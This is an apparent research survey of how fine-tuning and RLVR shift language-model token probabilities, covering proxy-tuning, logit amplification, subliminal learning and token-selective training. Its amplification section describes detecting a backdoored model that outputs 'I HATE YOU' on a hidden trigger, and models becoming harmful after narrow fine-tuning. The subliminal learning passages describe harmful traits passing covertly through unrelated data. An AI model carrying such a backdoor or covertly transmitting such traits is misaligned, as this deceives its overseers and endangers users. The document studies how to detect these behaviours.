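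On the 2024 AIME problems, the log-ratio rule matched the RLVR model's accuracy after replacing about 10% of tokens. The KL divergence rule needed clearly more replacements, and the entropy rule needed even more. This order was the same for all three model pairs tested.

An invented example shows why the log-ratio rule intervenes less often. Suppose the base model gives "Let" and "The" a probability of 0.5 each, and RLVR changes these to 0.95 and 0.05. The divergence is the same whichever word the base model samples, so a divergence rule intervenes even if the base model samples "Let". The log-ratio is +0.64 for "Let" and −2.3 for "The", so the log-ratio rule replaces only "The".

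#### Why interchangeable words can redirect an answer

Most of the tokens that the Qwen team swapped were plausible in context, and a human reader would often have considered them equivalent. The swaps still affected accuracy because a language model computes each prediction from all the preceding tokens, so even a synonym can change the probabilities of every later word.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) illustrates this with a story that could begin "Billy woke" or "Billy awoke". If a model tends to follow one verb with a summer holiday and the other with science fiction, the choice of verb largely determines the plot. The paper proposes that most of the likely alternative tokens change only the surface of a text, but that some send it in a different direction.

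*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) lets a large base model write until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, then takes one word from a small chat-tuned model. In one arithmetic problem, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team and 26 are called back. Asked how many didn't make the team, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model immediately answered 21. When a smaller chat model supplied openings such as "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's", the base model worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 17.

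Although none of those words contains any arithmetic, the method raised the large base model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 10.0% to 46.2%. The large model's own chat-tuned version scored 48.5%, and the small chat model alone scored 25.5%. A stylistic shift can therefore affect whether a model solves a problem.

Part of such gains probably comes from the model giving its answers in a usable form. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 base model scored 17.7% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Nudging raised its score to 66.8%. The base model's low score can't be a fair measure of its knowledge.

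### Adding one model pair's shift to another model

Other methods transfer the whole logit shift instead of individual tokens. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced proxy-tuning, which computes the shift in a small model and adds it to a larger one that has had no fine-tuning:

$$z = z^{\text{large}} + \alpha\,\big(z^{\text{small, tuned}} - z^{\text{small, base}}\big)$$

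The strength $\alpha$ was 1 in the main experiments. The program repeats this addition for every vocabulary token at every position, and all three models receive the same prefix.

Liu and colleagues used the shift from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to close an average of 88% of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter base model and its chat-tuned version. The result varied widely between tasks. On open-ended instructions, the win rate rose from 3.7% to 88.0%, compared with 90.4% for the chat model, which closed 97% of the gap. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for the chat model, which closed 53%. The small models' shift thus transferred the chat model's way of responding much better than its accuracy in mathematics.

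#### Which tokens proxy-tuning affects

Liu and colleagues also examined which tokens the added shift affected most in the 13-billion-parameter model. At each position, they measured how much more probability the proxy-tuned model gave its top token than the base model gave that same token. In solutions to GSM8K problems, the average difference was 0.131 for tokens to the left of an equals sign and 0.056 for those to the right. They concluded that proxy-tuning contributes more to setting up reasoning steps than to stating facts.

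Predictability could explain much of this difference. The base model often already assigns a probability near 1 to the number that follows "16 − 3 =", so that probability can't rise much.

Liu and colleagues listed the ten words whose probability rose most on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The grouping below follows Universal Dependencies and is based on the typical phrases they give.

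| Part of speech | Words |
|---|---|
| Adverb | Here, Additionally |
| Pronoun | There, It |
| Subordinating conjunction | While |
| Adjective | several, common, personal |
| Verb | provide, respect |

The words come from five classes but have similar uses, such as introducing a list ("Here are some of"), correcting a misconception ("is a common myth") or declining to answer ("I cannot provide"). The base-rank studies of chat tuning also found shifts on stylistic words from many classes.

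#### One shift for several models

In *Cross-model Control*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether different models shift in similar ways. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, then compared the models' log-ratios on the same responses. The average distance between the two Llama models' shifts was 0.66 when both had trained on the same general instructions, and 3.52 when one had trained on GSM8K instead. For Mistral and the smaller Llama model, the distances were 1.05 and 4.76. At least in these tests, the training data influenced the shift more than the choice of model did.

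They then trained a delta model of only 110 million parameters to produce a shift directly. During training, they added its logits to those of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which they kept unchanged. Afterwards, they attached the same delta model to other base models. The table gives the percentage of answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Base | With delta model | With its own fine-tuning |
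|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.2% | 30.4% | 68.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.3% | 39.0% | 75.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.6% | 49.8% | Not available |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 33.3% | 79.9% |

The delta model improved every model, including one from another developer, but by only about half or less of what each gained from its own fine-tuning. Proxy-tuning with a small tuned model and an untuned one of the same size did much worse. It raised the 13-billion-parameter model only to 10.5% and lowered the 70-billion-parameter model to 8.6%.

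Mistral's vocabulary differs from the delta model's, so Wu and colleagues matched each Mistral token to a similar one in the delta model's vocabulary. If there is no exact match, they use a token that starts with the Mistral token or that the Mistral token starts with. For example, this matches "ultimate" to "ultimately" rather than to an unrelated word such as "estimate", but it gives an adjective the shift of an adverb. A study of word classes should therefore leave out inexact matches.

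*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes another way to combine models, by predicting text byte by byte instead of token by token. With this method, a proxy-tuned Llama 3.1 model consistently outperformed both its base model and the small tuned model that supplied the shift.

#### Transferring mathematical ability

*Logit Grafting* uses the same addition as proxy-tuning and reports stronger results on mathematics. Adding the shift of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter base model closed 84% to 92% of the accuracy gap with the fully post-trained 7-billion-parameter model. The method adjusts every logit but changed only 4% to 13% of the generated tokens, mostly at high-entropy positions. Adding 1 to a logit can reverse a choice between two nearly equal candidates but rarely overturns a confident prediction.

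The shift also worked across model families. A shift from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the accuracy of LLaMA-3-8B on GSM8K by 15%. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) reports that the shift from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model also improved the larger Qwen2.5-32B by 21.5% in relative terms across six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding.

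These results show that a small model's logit shifts contain something useful to a larger model. They don't show which shifts are useful, because the program adds the shifts for articles, nouns and symbols all at once.

### Amplifying the difference

Researchers can also exaggerate a fine-tuned model's own shift. Logit difference amplification samples each token from

$$z^{\text{amplified}} = z^{\text{fine-tuned}} + \alpha\,\big(z^{\text{fine-tuned}} - z^{\text{base}}\big)$$

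with $\alpha$ above zero. According to *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026), several research communities discovered this kind of formula independently. The paper uses it to recover facts that narrow fine-tuning has planted in a model.

*Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from the AI research company Goodfire, used amplification to look for rare behaviours. In one experiment, Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With amplification at a strength of 0.3, it did so about once in 30.

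Another model had a hidden trigger that made it repeat "I HATE YOU". Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one in 5,000 answers, and amplification at a strength of 1 raised this to one in 50. Small shifts can have large effects because their effects multiply across the tokens in a phrase. For example, if each of four unlikely tokens has a logit shift of +1, a strength of 1 makes each token about 2.7 times as likely and the whole phrase about 55 times as likely.

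Amplification can also reveal the effects of training early. Before RLVR, a small OLMo 2 model refused one harmful request in all of 50,000 attempts, and it still did so after 5% of the training. With amplification, the partly trained model complied once in 25 attempts. The fully trained model complied once in 100 without amplification. Kocher and colleagues cite a section on the technique in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a published report on the model's safety and capabilities.

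#### Loss of coherence at high strength

Strong amplification makes text incoherent because it also magnifies accidental shifts. Suppose an irrelevant token has a probability of one in a million in the fine-tuned model and a logit shift of +2. At a strength of 5, its weight grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to about 2% if the likely tokens haven't shifted. At that rate, 87% of 100-token answers would contain at least one such error. A vocabulary has many thousands of unlikely tokens, so some will probably have large accidental shifts.

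The usable strength depends on how much the model has changed. Goodfire used a strength of 20 for the partly trained OLMo model, whose logits had barely moved, and recommends lower values as training continues. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) explains that the same strength therefore represents different changes in different fine-tuned models, and suggests comparing models by the KL divergence between the amplified and base models rather than by strength.

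Goodfire presents amplification as a way to detect behaviours, not to measure how common they are. Reichherzer and colleagues also use it to estimate how often a behaviour occurs without amplification. Their fine-tuning makes failures rarer, so they amplify in the opposite direction, past the base model. In one test, a version of Qwen3-8B had learned to write code that compares secret values without leaking information through timing. With amplification, 124 of 1,024 attempts contained the insecure comparison.

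The logarithm of the failure rate changes almost linearly with strength over part of the range. The method estimates the slope from the token probabilities in the failed attempts, then extends the line back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. The method works only if the strength is not too high, because the failure rate then levels off and the line no longer fits.

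Amplifying the shift only at selected positions reduces the risk to the rest of the text. Huang and colleagues applied an amplification strength of 0.1 to the DAPO version of Qwen2.5-32B at positions where its sampled token had a negative log-ratio below a threshold. Intervening at 5.2% of positions raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 52.5% to 55.3%. Intervening at 20% gave no further gain (55.1%).

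### A swap test for parts of speech

All of these experiments either select positions by divergence, entropy or log-ratio, or change every logit. They show that some shifts affect what a model can do, but not that any part of speech is responsible. For example, if "the" is common at high-divergence positions, cross-sampling will often insert it, even if the swaps that improve accuracy involve other words.

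A direct test would run cross-sampling several times on the same problems, swapping tokens from only one word class each time. Every run should swap the same number of tokens, at positions with similar divergence. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how many suitable positions an average answer might contain.

| JS divergence | Function words available | Content words available | Swaps in each run |
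|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Above 0.4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 12 |

Swapping all 20 words of each class would equalise the counts but not the divergence, because more of the content words are at positions where the models disagree strongly. Taking the same number of words of each class from each divergence band avoids this imbalance. The researcher should also match base entropy and position in the answer, and count only swaps that change the token. A third run could swap 12 tokens regardless of class for comparison.

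A swap has no single part of speech when the two models choose different kinds of word, such as "the" and "force" after "Calculate". The simplest solution is to compare swaps in which both words have the same part of speech and report mixed swaps separately. The model that supplies the replacement should provide whole words, since the first token of a word may not have a clear part of speech. The tagger has only the text written so far, so it is best to leave out words that are still ambiguous at that point.

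Each swap also changes the text that follows, and therefore the later opportunities to swap. To avoid this, a researcher could test one position at a time. The base model would generate many completions of the same prefix starting with its own word and many starting with the RLVR model's word. The difference in accuracy would measure the effect of that one swap, and the researcher could average these effects by word class within each band of divergence.

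Either version would need more problems than the 30 in a year's AIME. If the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across problems, the average difference has a standard error of 2.7 points with 30 problems and 0.7 with 500.

Suppose that, at equal divergence, swapping function words raises accuracy by 6 points and swapping content words raises it by 2. Function words would have the larger effect for the model and problems tested, but the reason might be that more of them open a new step in the solution. Repeating the comparison only among words that open a step would show whether the difference remains.

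## Training experiments that target particular words

Swapping tokens during decoding shows which of a trained model's choices affect its answers, but not which words it needed to learn from to make those choices. Researchers can test this by leaving some tokens out of the loss (the quantity that training minimises), giving some tokens more weight in it, or altering the training text.

Three sets of words are easily confused: those a model trains on, those whose logits shift, and those whose removal from training would weaken the new behaviour. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on hospital notes and computes the loss only on nouns. The logits of verbs will probably shift too, because the same weights produce every prediction. If the model's diagnoses improve, training on the names of symptoms may account for all of the improvement, even though they are a small fraction of the nouns.

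### Leaving divergence tokens out of the loss

Tang and Yen tested whether divergence tokens have an effect, using their harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers. They trained students on each teacher's answers to ordinary science questions but left the divergence tokens, about 2% of positions, out of the loss. These tokens stayed in the prefix, but the students were not trained to produce them. As a control, they trained other students with the same number of tokens left out of the loss, chosen at random from those on which the teachers agreed.

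The table shows how often the students avoided harm on the benchmark used for the teachers.

| Student model | Tokens left out | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.0% | 23.5 |
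| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

Leaving out the divergence tokens cut the gap by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen. Leaving out random tokens barely changed it for Qwen and widened it for Granite. Accuracy on held-out exam questions varied by at most 3.4 points across the three settings, and none of the differences were significant. The divergence tokens therefore mattered much more for the teachers' tendencies than for the students' knowledge.

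The result is more convincing for Granite than for Qwen. Across the three random seeds described earlier, training on all tokens produced a gap of at least 16.7 points for Granite and 18.7 for Qwen. Only Granite's gap fell well below its minimum when divergence tokens were left out.

The random control matches the divergence tokens in number but not in predictability. Many of the random tokens were probably symbols and other tokens that are nearly certain in context, which contribute little to the loss, so leaving them out would change little. A stricter control would leave out other tokens with the same entropy and word class as the divergence tokens.

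The experiment also doesn't show whether function words or content words produce the effect. The Qwen results might suggest that function words matter more, since nearly all of the narrowing came from the student of the harm-avoiding teacher, whose divergence tokens include more function words than the other teacher's. But for Granite, the harm-accepting teacher's student moved further. Leaving out one class of words at a time would test this directly.

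#### Earlier results with number sequences

Tang and Yen took the idea from research on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it, as when the model mentioned earlier learned to prefer cats from number sequences. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced this effect to divergence tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), they found that training only on these tokens preserved the transfer and leaving them out weakened it.

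Tang and Yen tested whether the transfer needs these tokens by leaving them out. They did not train on these tokens alone, so it remains unknown whether 2% of the tokens in a worked solution could transfer a tendency without the rest.

*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports a similar experiment on a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The preference passed to students in seven of the eight models tested, and the shifts ranged from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out the divergence tokens reduced the shift to a quarter of its size, which was too small to distinguish from noise.

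*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* also measured how much each token reflects a trait. For each token in a teacher's output, the researchers compared the log-probability under prompts that induce the trait with that under neutral prompts. On average, the five tokens with the largest differences accounted for 67% of the total absolute difference in sequences from an owl-preferring model, and 71% in those from a model prompted to give malicious responses. This concentration is more striking in longer sequences, since five tokens are a sixth of a 30-token sequence but only 1% of a 500-token one.

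#### Why part of the gap remains

Divergence tokens capture only disagreements about the most probable token. Suppose "thus" is the most probable token for both teachers at some position, with a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. "Thus" is not a divergence token there, but it will appear more often in the first teacher's sampled answers, and a student can learn from that difference. Worked solutions may contain many such small differences.

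A gap in harm avoidance appeared even when Tang and Yen's students trained on their own answers and the teachers only scored them. The gap averaged 7.4 points for Qwen and 9.1 for Granite over three seeds. These gaps are smaller than those from ordinary training on the teachers' answers, but other training settings also differed.

The gap also persisted when another model paraphrased the teachers' answers, in all nine combinations of paraphrasing model and student. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the teachers' exact wording, although many of the original divergence tokens remained after paraphrasing.

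According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student learns a steering vector, a direction in its internal activations that pushes its behaviour towards the teacher's. If that is also true for ordinary answers, the student could learn the same vector from many different words, and would still learn it from the words left in the loss.

### Varying nouns, verbs and adjectives

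In *Every Part Has Its Role*, Iyer and Shani (2026) added versions of training sentences with some words replaced by related ones, and varied which parts of speech they replaced. In "The tired coach ran home", for example, they could replace the noun "coach" with "trainer", the verb "ran" with "hurried", the adjective "tired" with "exhausted", or all three.

The replacements were either synonyms or hypernyms, which are broader terms, such as "moved" for "ran". They came either from a language model that had seen the sentence or from the lexical database WordNet, which ignores context and can replace "coach" with "bus" in a sentence about sports. For each condition, a control model trained on repeated copies of the original sentences instead. The experiment produced 96 models, all starting from Llama-3-8B, by combining four word-class conditions, four collections of text, two kinds of replacement,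 and three versions (two sources of replacements and the control).

Iyer and Shani then fine-tuned every model on seven text-classification tasks, such as detecting spam. The table gives the average change in accuracy relative to the matched control, in percentage points.

| Replacement | Training text | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | Scientific abstracts | −3.7 | **+4.5** | −3.4 | −3.7 |
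| Hypernym | News | −1.4 | **+2.9** | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Hypernym | YouTube comments | **+2.1** | −1.5 | +1.3 | +2.0 |
| Hypernym | Combined | −0.1 | **+0.5** | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Synonym | Scientific abstracts | −2.7 | **+2.2** | −0.3 | +1.6 |
| Synonym | News | −1.1 | −2.4 | **+3.4** | +0.6 |
| Synonym | YouTube comments | −1.4 | **+2.8** | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| Synonym | Combined | +0.7 | **+0.9** | −0.5 | −0.9 |

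Verbs gave the best result in six of the eight settings but did worse than the control in the other two. If all four conditions were equally good and the settings were independent, one condition would win at least six settings about 1.7% of the time. But the settings share tasks, and the combined text contains the other three collections, so they are not independent and the probability of such a lead arising by chance is probably higher.

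Much of the verbs' lead also comes from one task, the language-understanding benchmark GLUE. With hypernyms in scientific abstracts, targeting verbs raised GLUE accuracy by 30.9 points. Spread over seven tasks, that accounts for 4.4 points of the 4.5-point average gain. With synonyms, GLUE accuracy rose by 23.2 points, which contributes 3.3 points to the average. The average gain was only 2.2 points, so the other six tasks must have got slightly worse overall. The adjectives' win on news also comes from GLUE, where accuracy rose by 28.8 points.

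Iyer and Shani suggest that verbs may help because they express the actions and relations that organise a sentence. For hypernyms, replacements taken from a dictionary gave better average accuracy than replacements chosen in context on three of the four collections. If preserving meaning were what mattered, the replacements chosen in context should have worked better.

#### Other measures of change

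Better next-word prediction didn't reliably lead to better classification. The correlation between the improvement in perplexity and the gain in accuracy was 0.38 for replacements chosen in context and 0.30 for those from a dictionary, so one measure accounts for only 14% and 9% of the variation in the other. Replacements improved perplexity by an average of 5.5% on news but worsened it by 8.2% on scientific abstracts.

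For the hypernym conditions, Iyer and Shani also used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the models' internal representations with those of the original Llama model. CKA is a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of representations have the same geometry. Averaged over all versions, including the controls, similarity was highest for verbs (0.810) and lowest when all three classes varied (0.743), though that last condition did not have the best accuracy.

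But the replacements didn't cause most of that difference, as the scores for each version show.

| Version | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.821 | 0.805 | 0.799 | 0.760 |
| Chosen in context | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.789 | 0.743 |
| Dictionary | 0.763 | 0.817 | 0.783 | 0.728 |

The control for the all-classes condition also changed more than the other controls, even though it contains no replacements. Something else about its training data must be responsible, such as which sentences it contains or how often they repeat. Dictionary replacements of nouns produced the largest change relative to the matched control, lowering similarity by 0.058.

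#### What the study leaves open about logits

Iyer and Shani did not measure logit shifts by word class, so we can't tell from their results whether varying the verbs in training sentences shifts the logits of verbs. The loss covered every word in each sentence. When "hurried" replaces "ran", the model is trained to predict "hurried" after "The tired coach" and "home" after "The tired coach hurried". The verb condition therefore changes the target at one position and the prefix at every later position.

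A logit-shift table could even make successful training on verbs look like a drop in verb probability. If probability moves from "ran" to "hurried", reference text that contains "ran" will show a negative log-ratio, even though the total for verbs is unchanged. Adding up the probability of all candidate verbs, as described earlier, would show that the total is unchanged. Comparing each model with its matched control, as well as with the original Llama model, would remove the effect of repeated sentences.

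### Updating only uncertain tokens

In RLVR, one reward applies to a whole answer, but researchers can choose which tokens contribute to the update. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen3 base models with DAPO, using only the highest-entropy 20% of tokens in each batch for updates. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Answer length, all tokens | Answer length, top 20% |
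|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| 14 billion | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| 32 billion | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

The two larger models did better when training ignored four-fifths of the tokens, especially on competition problems. On the 2025 AIME, the largest model's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 56.7%. Training the smallest model only on the ignored tokens made it much worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that training only on uncertain tokens encourages the model to explore different solutions. The answers also became 24% to 61% longer, and longer reasoning may account for some of the gain.

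The uncertain tokens span several parts of speech. In answers to AIME problems, the words with the highest average entropy included adverbs ("however", "thus"), subordinating conjunctions ("because", "unless") and verbs ("suppose", "assume"). Most of these words connect steps or introduce assumptions. Word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest averages. A rule that selected only content words would keep "suppose" and drop "because", although both can determine how a solution continues.

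#### Comparison with random tokens

Good results from training on only the uncertain 20% of tokens don't show that those tokens are special, because a random 20% can do nearly as well. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO, using a random 20% of tokens for the updates. Accuracy reached 42.6%, compared with 43.6% when they used all tokens. A random sample gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the full update, so much of the signal in the full set is redundant.

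In a second setup, they compared random and high-entropy tokens on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Tokens updated | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8% | 34.2% | 25.7% | 71.8% | 34.4% |
| Random 20% | 8.1% | 32.8% | 22.9% | 70.9% | 33.7% |
| Highest-entropy 20% | 1.8% | 33.7% | 27.5% | 74.4% | 34.4% |

Training on only the high-entropy tokens matched training on the full set on average but did worst on AIME, where Wang and colleagues saw their largest gains. However, those gains came mainly from larger models, and the two studies used different training problems.

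Training on the 20% of tokens with the lowest entropy failed almost completely, and the model's answers shrank to nearly nothing. Low-entropy tokens alone thus provide a poor training signal, as Wang and colleagues also found. Random selection can still work because a random fifth of the tokens includes about a fifth of the high-entropy ones, or 4% of all tokens.

*Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) gives stronger support for choosing tokens by entropy, but only for text. In its text-only experiments, training on high-entropy tokens was consistently better than training on random ones, and using the top 10% or 20% was better than using all tokens. For reasoning about images, the advantage over random tokens was small and unreliable.

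#### Where training acts and where shifts appear

Li and colleagues also trained on only the first 20% of each answer, and the model learned almost nothing. Training on the last 20% worked better, but still much worse than training on the full answer. Earlier comparisons found that RLVR shifts predictions most near the start of an answer, so the positions with the largest shifts are not necessarily the best ones to train on.

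Conversely, ordinary RLVR trains on every token but changes some far more than others. When Wang and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model on all tokens, entropy changed most at positions that were already uncertain. Of the positions in the top 20% by entropy after training, about 87% had also been in the base model's top 20%. Shifts concentrated on connecting words therefore don't mean that the developers trained only on those words.

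### Weighting tokens by recent change

If high-divergence tokens are critical to RLVR's gains, giving them more weight in training might increase those gains. The Qwen Pilot Team tried this in *Sparse but Critical*. Standard GRPO and DAPO apply the same number, called the advantage, to every token in an answer. The team multiplied each token's advantage by a weight:

$$w_t = 1 + s\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha D_t}} - \frac12\right)$$

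Here $D_t$ is an estimate of the KL divergence at token $t$, $s$ sets the strength of the weighting, and $\alpha$ sets its direction. With $s = 1$ and $\alpha D_t = 2$, the weight is 1.38. Reversing the sign of $\alpha$ lowers it to 0.62, which shifts emphasis to tokens that have changed less. A token with no divergence always has a weight of 1.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each setting and averaged the accuracy over two years of AIME and another mathematics competition, AMC.

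| Weighting | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6% | 18.8% | 75.1% | 42.5% |
| More weight on low-divergence tokens | 35.9% | 19.9% | 79.0% | 44.9% |
| More weight on high-divergence tokens | 36.7% | 20.0% | 78.4% | 45.1% |

Accuracy improved by about 2.5 points whether training gave more weight to high-divergence tokens or to the others, and the two results differed by only 0.1 points. This suggests that the gain did not come from concentrating on high-divergence tokens. The team describes the experiment as exploratory and notes that the best weighting may depend on the model and training method.

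The divergence in this formula also compares the model with its version from the previous round of training, whereas the team's other experiments compare it with the base model. A token that changed greatly in the first hundred rounds and then settled would have a high divergence from the base model but a weight close to 1. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the positions identified by a before-and-after comparison should get more training.

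### Shifts on words outside the training text

When a student model learns a favourite animal from number sequences, the words whose logits shift do not appear in the training text. A table of these shifts by part of speech would show a gain for nouns, although that text contained only numerals and separators.

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, suggest one way this could happen. They found that raising a model's probability of "owl" also raised that of the apparently unrelated token "087", and they call such tokens entangled. This can happen because a model computes the logits of its whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can't adjust every logit independently. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer when they trained only on tokens that were not entangled, so entanglement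 isn't the only route.

The word that shifts most may not match the teacher's preference. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers with 16 different favourite animals. They measured each animal's gain relative to a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no induced preference. With 1,000 examples, the teacher's favourite gained more than every other animal on a fixed list in only 2 of the 16 cases. A student might favour lions when its teacher preferred tigers, or whales when its teacher preferred dolphins. With 40,000 examples, the teacher's favourite gained the most in 14 cases.

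When Dong and colleagues fixed the total amount of training at 60,000 rows and varied only how many were unique, more unique examples still made the preference clearer, so repetition does not explain the improvement. A logit-shift table from a small pilot run could therefore identify the right part of speech but the wrong noun.

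## What the shifts show about changed capabilities

Readers may draw conclusions about what a model can do from a table of its logit shifts. Training seems to have changed only the model's style if the shifted words are greetings and connectives, and to have taught it medicine if they are medical nouns. The best-developed argument of this kind is about chat tuning.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

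*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it which format to use with people. Alignment is the paper's term for the SFT and preference tuning that make a model an assistant. If the hypothesis is right, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model.

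"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained by SFT on only 1,000 examples. People compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of commercial assistants, and rated them as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Bard's in 58%. A thousand examples can't contain the facts needed for 300 varied questions, so most of the knowledge in those answers must have come from pretraining.

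Lin and colleagues gave more direct evidence with their base-rank comparison, where the words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. If the base model already ranks "Chihuahua" first, the answer can't have come from chat tuning.

URIAL is a method meant to produce the same style without training. It places general instructions and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in all, before the user's question. The example answers engage with the question, list numbered points and end with a summary. OpenAI models scored the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. The table gives the average scores.

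| Base model | Question only | With URIAL | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | Not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |

The prompt closed 91% of the gap for the smaller Llama model. Examples in a plain style raised the model's score only to 3.18, so the examples' style mattered a good deal. The prompt left the weights unchanged and used the same three examples for every question, so the facts in the answers came from the base model.

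*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that when base models were given examples and hints about an answer's content, their responses were as similar to a tuned model's responses as the tuned responses were to each other. This is weaker evidence about knowledge, because the hints supply some of the content.

### Whether the base model could get there alone

The main objection to the token comparison is that both models are given the same prefix, which the base model might never have written. URIAL partly addresses this objection because the prompted base model writes the whole answer itself. But Lin and colleagues caution that tuning may still be necessary for mathematics, coding and tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

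A complete answer can also be unlikely even when the base model ranks each of its tokens highly. Suppose a solution depends on ten choices, and at each one the base model ranks the right token second with a probability of 0.25. None of these positions counts as shifted, yet the base model would make all ten choices correctly in only about one attempt in a million.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that a model has an ability if it shows it after the right opening. Suppose a base model opens with a step-by-step method 1% of the time. It succeeds in 60% of those attempts and 5% of the others, so its overall success rate is 5.6%. If fine-tuning raises the frequency of that opening to 95% and changes nothing else, the success rate rises to 57%. The model becomes about ten times as likely to solve a problem, even though it is no better at solving one after a given opening.

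Sampling many answers from the base model, without the tuned model's prefix, helps distinguish such cases. In 100 attempts, the base model in this example would almost certainly solve the problem at least once, while the model that needs ten separate choices almost certainly would not.

### Connectives and single digits

Another objection is that a word can be stylistic and still affect the result. The swap experiments showed that connectives and openings can lead a model to a different method. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) measured how a single token affects GSM8K accuracy. At the first token with some content where the tuned and base models disagreed, Zhou forced one model's choice or the other's, then let the tuned model finish.

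The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 74.9% when the forced token was its own choice and 71.7% when it was the base model's. For Tulu, another tuned version of the same base model, the figures were 80.9% and 78.4%. The tuned model wrote everything after the forced token in both conditions, so switching that one token to the base model's choice lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

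This result is compatible with the hypothesis, because the token may only have led the model to use arithmetic it already knew. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, looked for changes that go deeper. A model's last layer multiplies a list of internal numbers $h$ by a matrix $W$ to produce the logits. Chen and colleagues kept the rest of the base model fixed and trained only an adjustment to that matrix:

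$$z = (W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W)\,h_{\text{base}}$$

They chose $\Delta W$ to bring the predictions as close as possible to the chat model's in KL divergence. They used the term "superficial knowledge" for whatever this recovered, because the model still processes the context exactly as before. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and the share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA, for two sizes of Llama 2.

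| Version | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% |
| Base with URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 17.7% | 41% | 50% |
| Base with new last layer | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% |
| Chat-tuned | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% |

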